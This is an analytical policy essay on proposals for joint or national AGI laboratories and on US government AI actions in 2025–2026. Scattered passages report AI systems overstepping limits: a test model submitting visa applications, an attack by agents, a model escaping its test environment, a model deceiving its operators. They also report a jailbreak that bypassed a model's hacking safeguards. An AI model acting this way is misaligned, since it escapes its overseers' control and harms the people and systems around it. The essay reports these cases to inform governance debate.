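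A government could also create both institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a design in which an international agency monitors computing power and one joint facility carries out all frontier training runs. Only countries that made a verifiable promise to use computing power safely could import large numbers of advanced chips. The facility would share its finished models with other users under the agency's supervision. As in the American plan of 1946, inspectors would only have to look for forbidden work outside the facility. But the design needs the same worldwide agreement as MAGIC and would also weaken as training became more efficient.

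A research institute could help an inspectorate without having any monopoly. Inspectors can count chips today, but they have no reliable test of whether a system much more capable than current ones would stay under control. The institute could help develop such tests, and Marcus's argument that companies underinvest in this kind of work applies here too. A government that cares mainly about safety should still put the inspectorate first, because it would act on the companies that already lead. Neither institution will satisfy a government that cares mainly about independence, since it wants a competitor to the American companies.

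### Whether Europe could reach the frontier

Independence became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, over a domestic worry about cybersecurity. US allies lost access too. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks officials in Washington had barely considered the effect on allies. He concludes that if the best systems bring decisive economic and military power, and the United States will not reliably share them, a country needs its own frontier system whatever it costs, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre".

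Leicht is skeptical and wants others to acknowledge how much such a project would cost. He would still rather see allies bargain for access to American AI and make themselves useful to the American industry. But he thinks a determined group of countries might have enough energy, talent and money, and perhaps even chips, to build a frontier model, though none of them could do it alone. Governments would have to pay because these countries' capital markets are too shallow for private investors to fund it, and the market offers little reward for coming second. He notes that even xAI, Elon Musk's company, had started renting its computing power to Anthropic.

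Money might not be the hardest part, because Leicht expects the United States to resist. It could threaten to withdraw trade or military cooperation, or offer one member large data centers and an exemption from export controls for leaving. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given how much they depend on American protection. The most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, counts Britain among the founding partners. To stop members from defecting, Leicht suggests that they hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way they cannot easily reverse. CERN's convention would be a poor model here, because it lets members leave when they like.

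Petropoulos and colleagues reply to such pessimism by citing DeepSeek, which succeeded with relatively few resources. They argue that progress had come to depend less on scale and more on new training methods, which gave latecomers a chance to catch up. DeepSeek is good evidence that a clever team can stay close behind the leaders. But it never overtook them, and they can use its methods on far more chips. According to the footnotes of *Building CERN for AI*, the most that the EU would spend on computing for one of its "AI factories" would buy about 5,000 leading Nvidia chips, while private developers were building clusters of more than 100,000.

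The Oxford researchers have a better reply, because their plan doesn't require matching the best American model on every task. They think companies in high-value industries want AI that they can control and rely on, and that countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to provide it. A laboratory with that goal could succeed commercially while staying behind the frontier. It would not protect its members in the future Leicht fears, in which only the most powerful systems matter, but a hospital or a tax office would still have an AI system to use if the US government cut off access again.

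The proposed budgets are far below what the leaders spend. The Centre's €30–35 billion over three years is, per year, less than a twentieth of what four American companies invested in 2025. The European Future AI Lab will start with about a thirtieth of the Centre's total. With that budget, the Lab could do useful research and perhaps train a good specialized model, but it could not replace Fable 5.

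## A joint laboratory led by the United States and its allies

Leicht would rather see allies bargain for access to American AI than spend heavily on a rival. Under several other proposals, the United States would build AGI together with its allies, who would own part of the project and vote on its most serious decisions. In Aschenbrenner's coalition of democracies, allies would instead join an American project, and he gives them no formal vote.

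### How Intelsat began

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that the usual precedents, the Manhattan Project and CERN, fit imperfectly. The Manhattan Project was military and CERN is scientific, whereas people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Their model is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built the first global network of communications satellites and sold a commercial service that also had strategic value.

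The United States could have built the network alone. It launched its first communications satellite in 1958, seven years before the Soviet Union and sixteen years before France and Germany. But it was losing the rest of the space race, and in April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win. One of their answers was a global satellite network that would reach developing countries and draw them toward the West. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, but that system would have served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. Telecommunications carriers and the public each held half its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

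American officials kept the United Nations out of the negotiations because they feared that the Soviet Union would stall and expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. They bargained with the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress had acted. Members invested capital and paid to use the system. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

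### One vote under the 1964 rules

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance calls within a country also counted, so calls to Hawaii raised the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, which left about 31.4% for the Europeans.

Suppose COMSAT wanted to award a contract for a new satellite. Contracts were among fourteen kinds of important decision that needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, or 72.6% in all. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had only 68.6%, so they also needed European countries with at least four percentage points. After 60 days, however, the extra votes required for a contract fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Japan and Australia held between them. Together, the Europeans could therefore delay the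 contract by two months, but they could block it permanently only by winning over one of those three. The other members couldn't award it without the United States, since they had only 39.9% of the votes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The American share fell as more countries joined. New members could hold up to 17% of the votes in total, and the founders gave up votes in proportion to their shares. Forethought says that this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, but reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, which is not a majority. A starting share of 61% would have fallen to 50.6%, so the 60.1% may be a misprint.

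The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for favorable early terms. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40%, however much it used the system. They also ended COMSAT's management of the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979, and let members set up regional systems. The United States had expected to lose influence and thought the trade worthwhile, because the choices that mattered most to it came early. It secured satellites that stay above a fixed point on the ground, which it wanted because they work with cheap ground stations that poor countries could afford.

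### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought drafted a treaty based on this precedent. Its central idea is to give allies real influence over a few decisions and let the United States make the rest. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished and says the group does not plan to continue it. A separate Forethought study examines whether the West should have a single project at all.

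The draft lists nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. As with Intelsat, the first treaty would be temporary, and members would replace it within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

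Votes would be based on investment instead of use. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the limit on training, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. But choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's values, and deploying a model or releasing its weights would each need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

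If the project's leaders want to deploy a new model, the nine founders together have 67% of the votes, just enough to approve it. If one ally with an average share refuses, the total falls to about 65%, and the remaining founders need support from later members. The two-thirds rule may limit American power much less than these figures suggest, because companies could buy equity without getting votes, and the draft does not say whether the two thirds would then be counted from the voting shares alone. If only voting shares counted and no other country had yet acquired votes, the United States would have 52 of 67, or 78%, and could approve the deployment by itself.

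The allies' only protection would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. The United States would need five partners, and any four founders could block a decision. An ally negotiating this treaty should therefore care more about being a founder than about its share of the equity.

The United States might object that 52% of the votes is too small a share. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that Americans control about 75% of the world's AI compute. If votes were proportional to use, as they were in Intelsat, the United States could claim about three quarters of them.

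The draft also includes safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement and seizes the project once it has AGI. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that shut the data centers down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them required the consent of six. These measures would help, but encryption protects stored copies better than a system in daily use, because a model must be unlocked to run. If each leader could use the switches alone, a spy or a frightened prime minister in one country could shut down the whole project, but if many leaders had to agree, the United States might have time to disconnect the switches on its own territory.

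### Why Washington or its allies would agree

Forethought thinks the United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. ASML and TSMC could expand production with a guaranteed customer, and members could agree not to supply countries that broke the rules. Some American researchers who would refuse to work for a national project might also join an international one and accept its security measures.

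Allies could also pressure the United States by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem far-fetched now. It expects them to become more believable if leaders conclude that superintelligence is close, because a country left out might then lose all its power. But it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing the cost would be a larger part of the appeal, though American companies have not needed such help so far.

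The allies' alternative to a joint laboratory is an AGI that the United States controls without them. They saw a mild version of this in June 2026, when Washington shut off Fable 5. That month, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks at the G7 summit in France, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that several policy specialists at a meeting in Ottawa instead wanted countries like Canada to form an authority separate from both the United States and China. One said that people working at American AI companies doubted their own government's good faith. Another said that if Carney called for a pause on his own, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips and so had no leverage.

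Current cooperation between allies is much more modest. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (October 2026) announced that the two countries would share information about the risks of frontier AI, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. This cooperation builds trust and expertise that a joint laboratory would need, but neither country gives up any control over its own AI development.

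### A partnership, an inspectorate and a chip treaty

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes combining an allied project with rules for countries outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the project as a public-private partnership and adds three other institutions. Each country would regulate its own developers, who would at first notify the government of their largest training runs and might later need approval for them. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and check that countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips.

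Belfield concentrates on chips because so few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the goods under nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number, and auditors would carry out random checks that chips were where their owners said. Inspectors could also send mathematical challenges to chips in a data center. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for a secret training run, and inspectors could run this test without seeing what the chip was computing.

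The partnership would start with a pilot project. If that went well, the governments and companies would invest more, then absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally negotiate with adversaries. This plan is easier to begin than Forethought's treaty because nobody has to stop work before the pilot. But companies would keep racing one another until the partnership absorbed them. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or even decades to build, which would be too slow if AGI arrives soon. In that case, other writers suggest leaving development in private companies and spreading their shares among investors in many countries.

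The United States would get companies and allies with reasons to help, and Belfield thinks the project would seem more legitimate than one run by a single country or by technology companies. Allies would get a part in the project and a secure supply of chips. China could in principle get chips too, if it accepted inspection. But if the partnership did all the frontier training, China could use those chips only to run models and train lesser ones, which would make the offer unattractive to it. If certified countries could still train frontier models, the chips would help China catch up, which would make the offer risky for the United States.

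### The comparison with an "AGI Manhattan Project"

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has considered what a laboratory would look like if countries decided to cooperate closely. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare the advantages and disadvantages of such a laboratory with those of a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project". Forethought similarly compares the allied project it proposes with a national one.

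Forethought thinks the main advantage of an allied project is that it makes dictatorship less likely. A president who controlled superintelligence might no longer need voters or Congress, but partner governments would insist on checks because each would fear the others. This argument is plausible for decisions that need the partners' consent, but weaker for daily management, which the draft leaves to the United States.

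Other countries would also be more likely to accept a joint project as legitimate and to receive a formal share of its benefits. A national project could share them too, but its government could change its mind after the next election.

Forethought thinks pooling resources might lengthen the lead and so reduce the pressure to build dangerous weapons. Allies could add only a little to the computing power Americans already control. They would contribute more by supplying skilled people and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from rivals, but the United States can get much of that through export controls without giving allies a vote.

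A national project has an advantage over a joint one in speed and secrecy. Involving more governments adds bureaucracy, so a joint project might fall behind or handle a dangerous system badly, and more people would have access to secrets. Harris and Harris found serious security failures at companies in one country, and an allied project would have to meet the same security standard across nine countries.

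Cass-Beggs and colleagues look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, for day-to-day rules. They also discuss how the laboratory would keep its research from leaking, and how it would identify and respond to a global threat that emerged from AI development. Biosafety rules are useful for deciding who may enter, which experiments need approval and what to do after an accident. They are less useful once an AI system works well, because members would want to use the system outside the laboratory, whereas a virus can be kept inside indefinitely.

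### Whether to include China

An allied project that leaves China out could become one side of a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind an American race for superintelligence are also reasons to avoid it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, a country that is about to lose has a motive to attack before its rival finishes. They think a race would also make loss of control more likely and weaken liberal democracy. Giving allies votes in the project might reduce the danger to democracy, but China would have as much to fear from a superintelligence owned by nine countries as from one owned by the United States. The larger training runs that Forethought wants would also make superintelligence arrive sooner, which it accepts in exchange for being able to stop and start development.

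Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union, but it is a weak guide to whether a Western AI consortium could succeed without its main rival. The Soviet Union had little need for an international satellite system because most of its long-distance communications were domestic. The network it started in 1971 remained small and took nothing away from Intelsat's members. The United States was also several years ahead in satellite technology, whereas its lead in AI is about half a year.

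Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but notes that a small group can agree faster, run a project more easily and share military secrets with less risk. It therefore proposes giving a few founders full access to the technology and offering other countries a lesser form of membership later. The 2026 draft invites China to join on those terms. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make the plan more acceptable to Beijing. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would therefore start with fewer rights than New Zealand.

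China could qualify for benefits without joining if it gave up frontier training. It would get cheap access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the equity set aside for such countries would be divided equally among them and the other half by population. With about a sixth of the world's people, China would receive a little under 1% of all equity, compared with 52% for the United States. As a member, it could buy more, but even buying the whole 23% on sale would not give it a veto, because the nine founders could still reach two thirds without it.

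The promise about sovereignty would matter more to Beijing than the money, but keeping it would depend on the goodwill of countries that might soon be too powerful to resist. Forethought itself says it is an open question whether anyone could enforce such commitments after one member gained a decisive advantage.

Forethought suggests two other measures that might make the arrangement less threatening. One is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially automated AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting, which would give outsiders less reason to race. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the two. The other is an international convention to draft treaties, held once AI crosses a set threshold of ability. The United States would convene it and pause frontier development for a month. Forethought doubts that enforcement would work. The timetable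 is also a problem. Forethought cites Intelsat as an example of quick diplomacy, but it took two years to get from an act of Congress to a signed agreement among friendly countries.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If both countries owned the leading laboratory, neither would have to fear that the other would build AGI first. But each would be giving its main military competitor the technology it most wanted to protect, and either might copy the model weights and continue alone. The security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed would be very unlikely to accept a jointly owned laboratory.

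The two countries could also agree on limits without sharing a laboratory. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and would verify compliance because the two countries don't trust each other. This avoids the worst security problem, because neither country has to show the other how to build its best models. It also gives China the same obligations as the United States, unlike Forethought's treaty.

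An allied laboratory could operate under such an agreement if the limits also applied to it. The allies would have to make the offer early. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after the partnership has absorbed the other frontier projects. By then China would be facing a single Western project with most of the world's advanced chips, and would have good reason to suspect the offer, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. If the allies negotiated while the partnership was still a pilot, it would be less of a threat to China, and they would have less to give up. They would also have to let China verify what their own data centers were doing, which none of the nine governments has offered.

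## What the US government has done since 2024

By December 2026, none of the joint laboratories described so far existed, and the US government had no AGI project of its own. It had compared a science program to the Manhattan Project and briefly forced a leading model off the market, but it still left building AGI to private companies. Its influence over those companies grew during 2026, partly through powers that Congress had created for other purposes.

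### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he declared that the United States was in a race for dominance in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He put the Department of Energy in charge, which, like its national laboratories, grew out of the Manhattan Project.

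The department is to build a platform that links the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing and the scientific data the government has collected over decades. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a closed loop. In a search for a better battery material, for example, a model might propose thousands of compounds, a supercomputer would simulate them, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the best fifty. The results would then go back into the model.

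Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. It had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

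The order set no budget, and the program depends on whatever money Congress provides. Companies and universities take part in Genesis through research agreements but keep their own laboratories and plans. The department decides how to vet participants and who will own the discoveries.

The order doesn't mention AGI. Its purpose is to apply AI to science, and most of the models it describes are specialized, so the program could fully succeed without bringing AGI any closer. With at least 20 goals, Genesis looks more like the federal energy research of the 1970s than the Manhattan Project. Of the plans for a CERN for AI, the European institute for AI in science is the most similar to Genesis.

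Genesis could still make a later AGI project easier to start. The Energy Department would already have secure computing, procedures for vetting outsiders and working agreements with AI companies. Harris and Harris considered the department a possible supervisor for their project. But the order doesn't let the department direct what frontier developers build. It also doesn't require developers to share their best methods with one another.

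### Voluntary review of new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that gave officials early access to some frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and officials help choose those partners.

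All of this is voluntary, and Trump explicitly ruled out using the review to create a mandatory license for new models. An official who found something alarming during the 30 days could therefore warn the developer but could not use the review to stop the release. The test also covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its operators might never qualify for review.

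Officials had 60 days to work out the details with the companies, and they kept the resulting framework confidential. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the test itself secret is reasonable, because a published test would show attackers which skills matter, but secrecy is harder to justify for the terms on which companies give the government access.

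### How Fable 5 went offline

The government used a compulsory system ten days after promising a voluntary one. Anthropic had launched two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, released to the public, had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, went only to selected users. Amazon researchers then reported a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the jailbreak let the model find certain software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

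On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both versions. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government did not order a general shutdown.

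The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic complied but objected that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, and outsiders could not check its claims against the government's evidence, which was unpublished.

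Anthropic then worked with the Commerce Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Anthropic left the model itself unchanged and added a filter that recognizes requests linked to the jailbreak and sends them to an older, weaker model. The company claims the filter blocks the jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases. The department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Mythos 5 stayed limited to a few vetted American organizations.

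The shutdown weakens a common argument for a national project, that the government must own AGI development to be able to stop a dangerous system. Officials took a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market in a day, without a new law or a stake in the company. The same power could also disrupt research. An order barring foreign employees from an unreleased model could severely slow its development, even though many of the foreign-born researchers at the leading companies may since have become citizens or permanent residents.

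However, the rule was a crude safety measure. A jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it, so a rule based on nationality worked only because Anthropic could not apply it precisely. A company that checked its users' passports could have kept the model running for Americans. The government also published no standard for stopping a model or letting it return. Hastings-Woodhouse would give both decisions to a board with powers set in law. Anthropic wants something closer to her approach. In a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute.

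### Pressure on companies by other means

Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop those limits. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*), which steers the military and its contractors away from a supplier. The two measures were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as essential to the military and the second treated it as a supplier to avoid. Both pressured the company to accept the government's terms while leaving it in private hands.

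Trump also influenced who runs the chip designer Nvidia, though no law gives a president a say in that. Its head, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November while the board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back, and they reinstated him 11 days later, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The directors had good reason to listen because Trump's administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad.

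The administration did not always use its power over chips to lengthen the American lead. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The department also tightened its rules in November. Even so, a government committed to the race that the US-China commission described in 2024 would hardly have approved the sales.

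### The September order and the Accord

Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House on 29 September 2026. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The order does not change what any agency may do. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it leaves existing regulations and contracts as they are. The order also gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term for Congress.

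The change makes official names misleading, because "super intelligence" in federal documents now covers ordinary chatbots, which nearly everyone else in this debate would exclude. If Congress wrote the administration's broad definition into law, a later bill to ban superintelligence would have to use another term or risk banning AI in general.

At the meeting, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which runs Elon Musk's AI business) also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord adds no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

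The companies promised four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and for attempts to enter computer systems without permission. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix any faults, and an outside auditor will check it again. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and see that managers act on them.

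If a model in training escapes its test environment, the monitoring should detect the escape, and the internal team should stop it and close the gap. The auditor should ask why the gap existed, and the board committee should make sure managers don't restart training too soon. Each step depends on people the company employs, pays or appoints. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

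The administration preferred this arrangement to regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The signatories say in the Accord only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

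On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of December 2026. The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The dates make compliance easier to check than it was in September, but there is still no penalty for missing one, and the companies have not promised to delay a model if they do.

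Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A government project could avoid this problem because one organization can slow its own work without an agreement with competitors. A law that set the same limit for every company could also avoid it.

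### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

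The Force is a committee of officials who already have other jobs, and its tasks do not include building anything. Trump asked it to keep the United States ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules.

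The study will cover attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability", which comes closest of the three to loss of control. Michael is to create a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, jailbreaks and similar incidents. Clayton and the national cyber director lead a working group on the Accord.

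Before that meeting, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to fix problems. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders can put pressure on companies, because Ferguson's commission can investigate them and Michael's department is a major customer. But the Force relies on authority its members already had. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force will look for ways to improve the response to incidents under existing law.

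The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions that involve AI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is meant to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law. It also advises on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Its prosecutors could help protect model weights from theft, one of the jobs that both Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris want a national project to do.

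Clayton explained the administration's priorities by telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Advocates of a race give the same reason, but he and Trump have drawn a different conclusion from it than the US-China commission did in 2024. They expect private companies to win the race and want the government to remove obstacles for them, watch for accidents and punish thieves.

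In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks could eventually lead to verified limits like those Scher and colleagues propose, but they do not require either country to stop a training run or admit an inspector.

### A nationalization clause in a safety bill

The strongest form of state control has appeared in a congressional bill about safety. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying their most advanced models unless they took part. Companies that broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day.

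If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the clause on nationalization would require the program's staff to draw up options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Congress could then adopt or ignore the plan. The bill itself would not nationalize any company or give the department power to do so.

That is a modest step, but it addresses a weakness in the panicked takeover that Aschenbrenner forecasts. A plan written in advance would let officials settle some questions about security, ownership and the right to stop before a crisis. Hawley and Blumenthal treat nationalization as a way to prevent superintelligence as well as manage it, so their plan need not involve building it.

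Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The argument over nationalization

Outside Congress, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization in October 2026. Schneier had made a narrower case earlier that year, based on public benefit. The US-China commission's supporters and most safety advocates start from other goals, so public ownership now has a third group of supporters, who care most about who profits from AI and who is accountable for it.

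All three groups can cite events from the past year to support their positions. The July attack by OpenAI's agents suggests that private developers cannot yet contain their own systems. The government's main responses were an order about terminology, a voluntary accord and a committee. It also showed in June that it would intervene abruptly when worried. A supporter of nationalization can argue that the government has already taken some control and should now accept responsibility for it.

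Administration officials reject the premise. In his June order, Trump credited the American lead to private industry's talent and his refusal to burden it with regulation. Since his administration refuses to license models, it is unlikely to want to own them. Clayton's fear of coming second also weighs against a takeover, which would interrupt work at every leading company for months and could use up much of the American lead. Tooze's warning about the stock market is another reason for caution.

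People who want stronger controls can also oppose nationalization because they think less drastic measures would be enough. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. It also wants mandatory incident reports and liability rules. The power to halt deployment would have covered the Fable 5 case without relying on export law. But it would not cover a model that a company used only internally, where a dangerous system could cause harm before anyone deployed it. A regulator would also need authority over training to match what an owner could do.

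The president probably could not nationalize the AI companies without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners for property it takes. A lasting takeover would therefore require Congress to pass a law and appropriate an enormous sum.

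### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and they take over in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and their allies plan to investigate the Nvidia affair, the administration's chip sales and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. These plans mainly involve investigating and regulating private companies, and they do not include a public AGI project.

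Investigations are the easiest part to deliver, because a committee can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans to pass them. They would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted.

The most developed safety proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Much like the Accord, it includes internal risk management and independent evaluation, but it would require them by law. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Harris and Harris also worry about that stage of development, as does Hastings-Woodhouse,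 but they would all manage it inside a government project.

Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than its own rules. States have moved faster than Congress. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has passed laws to validate AI auditors. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30.

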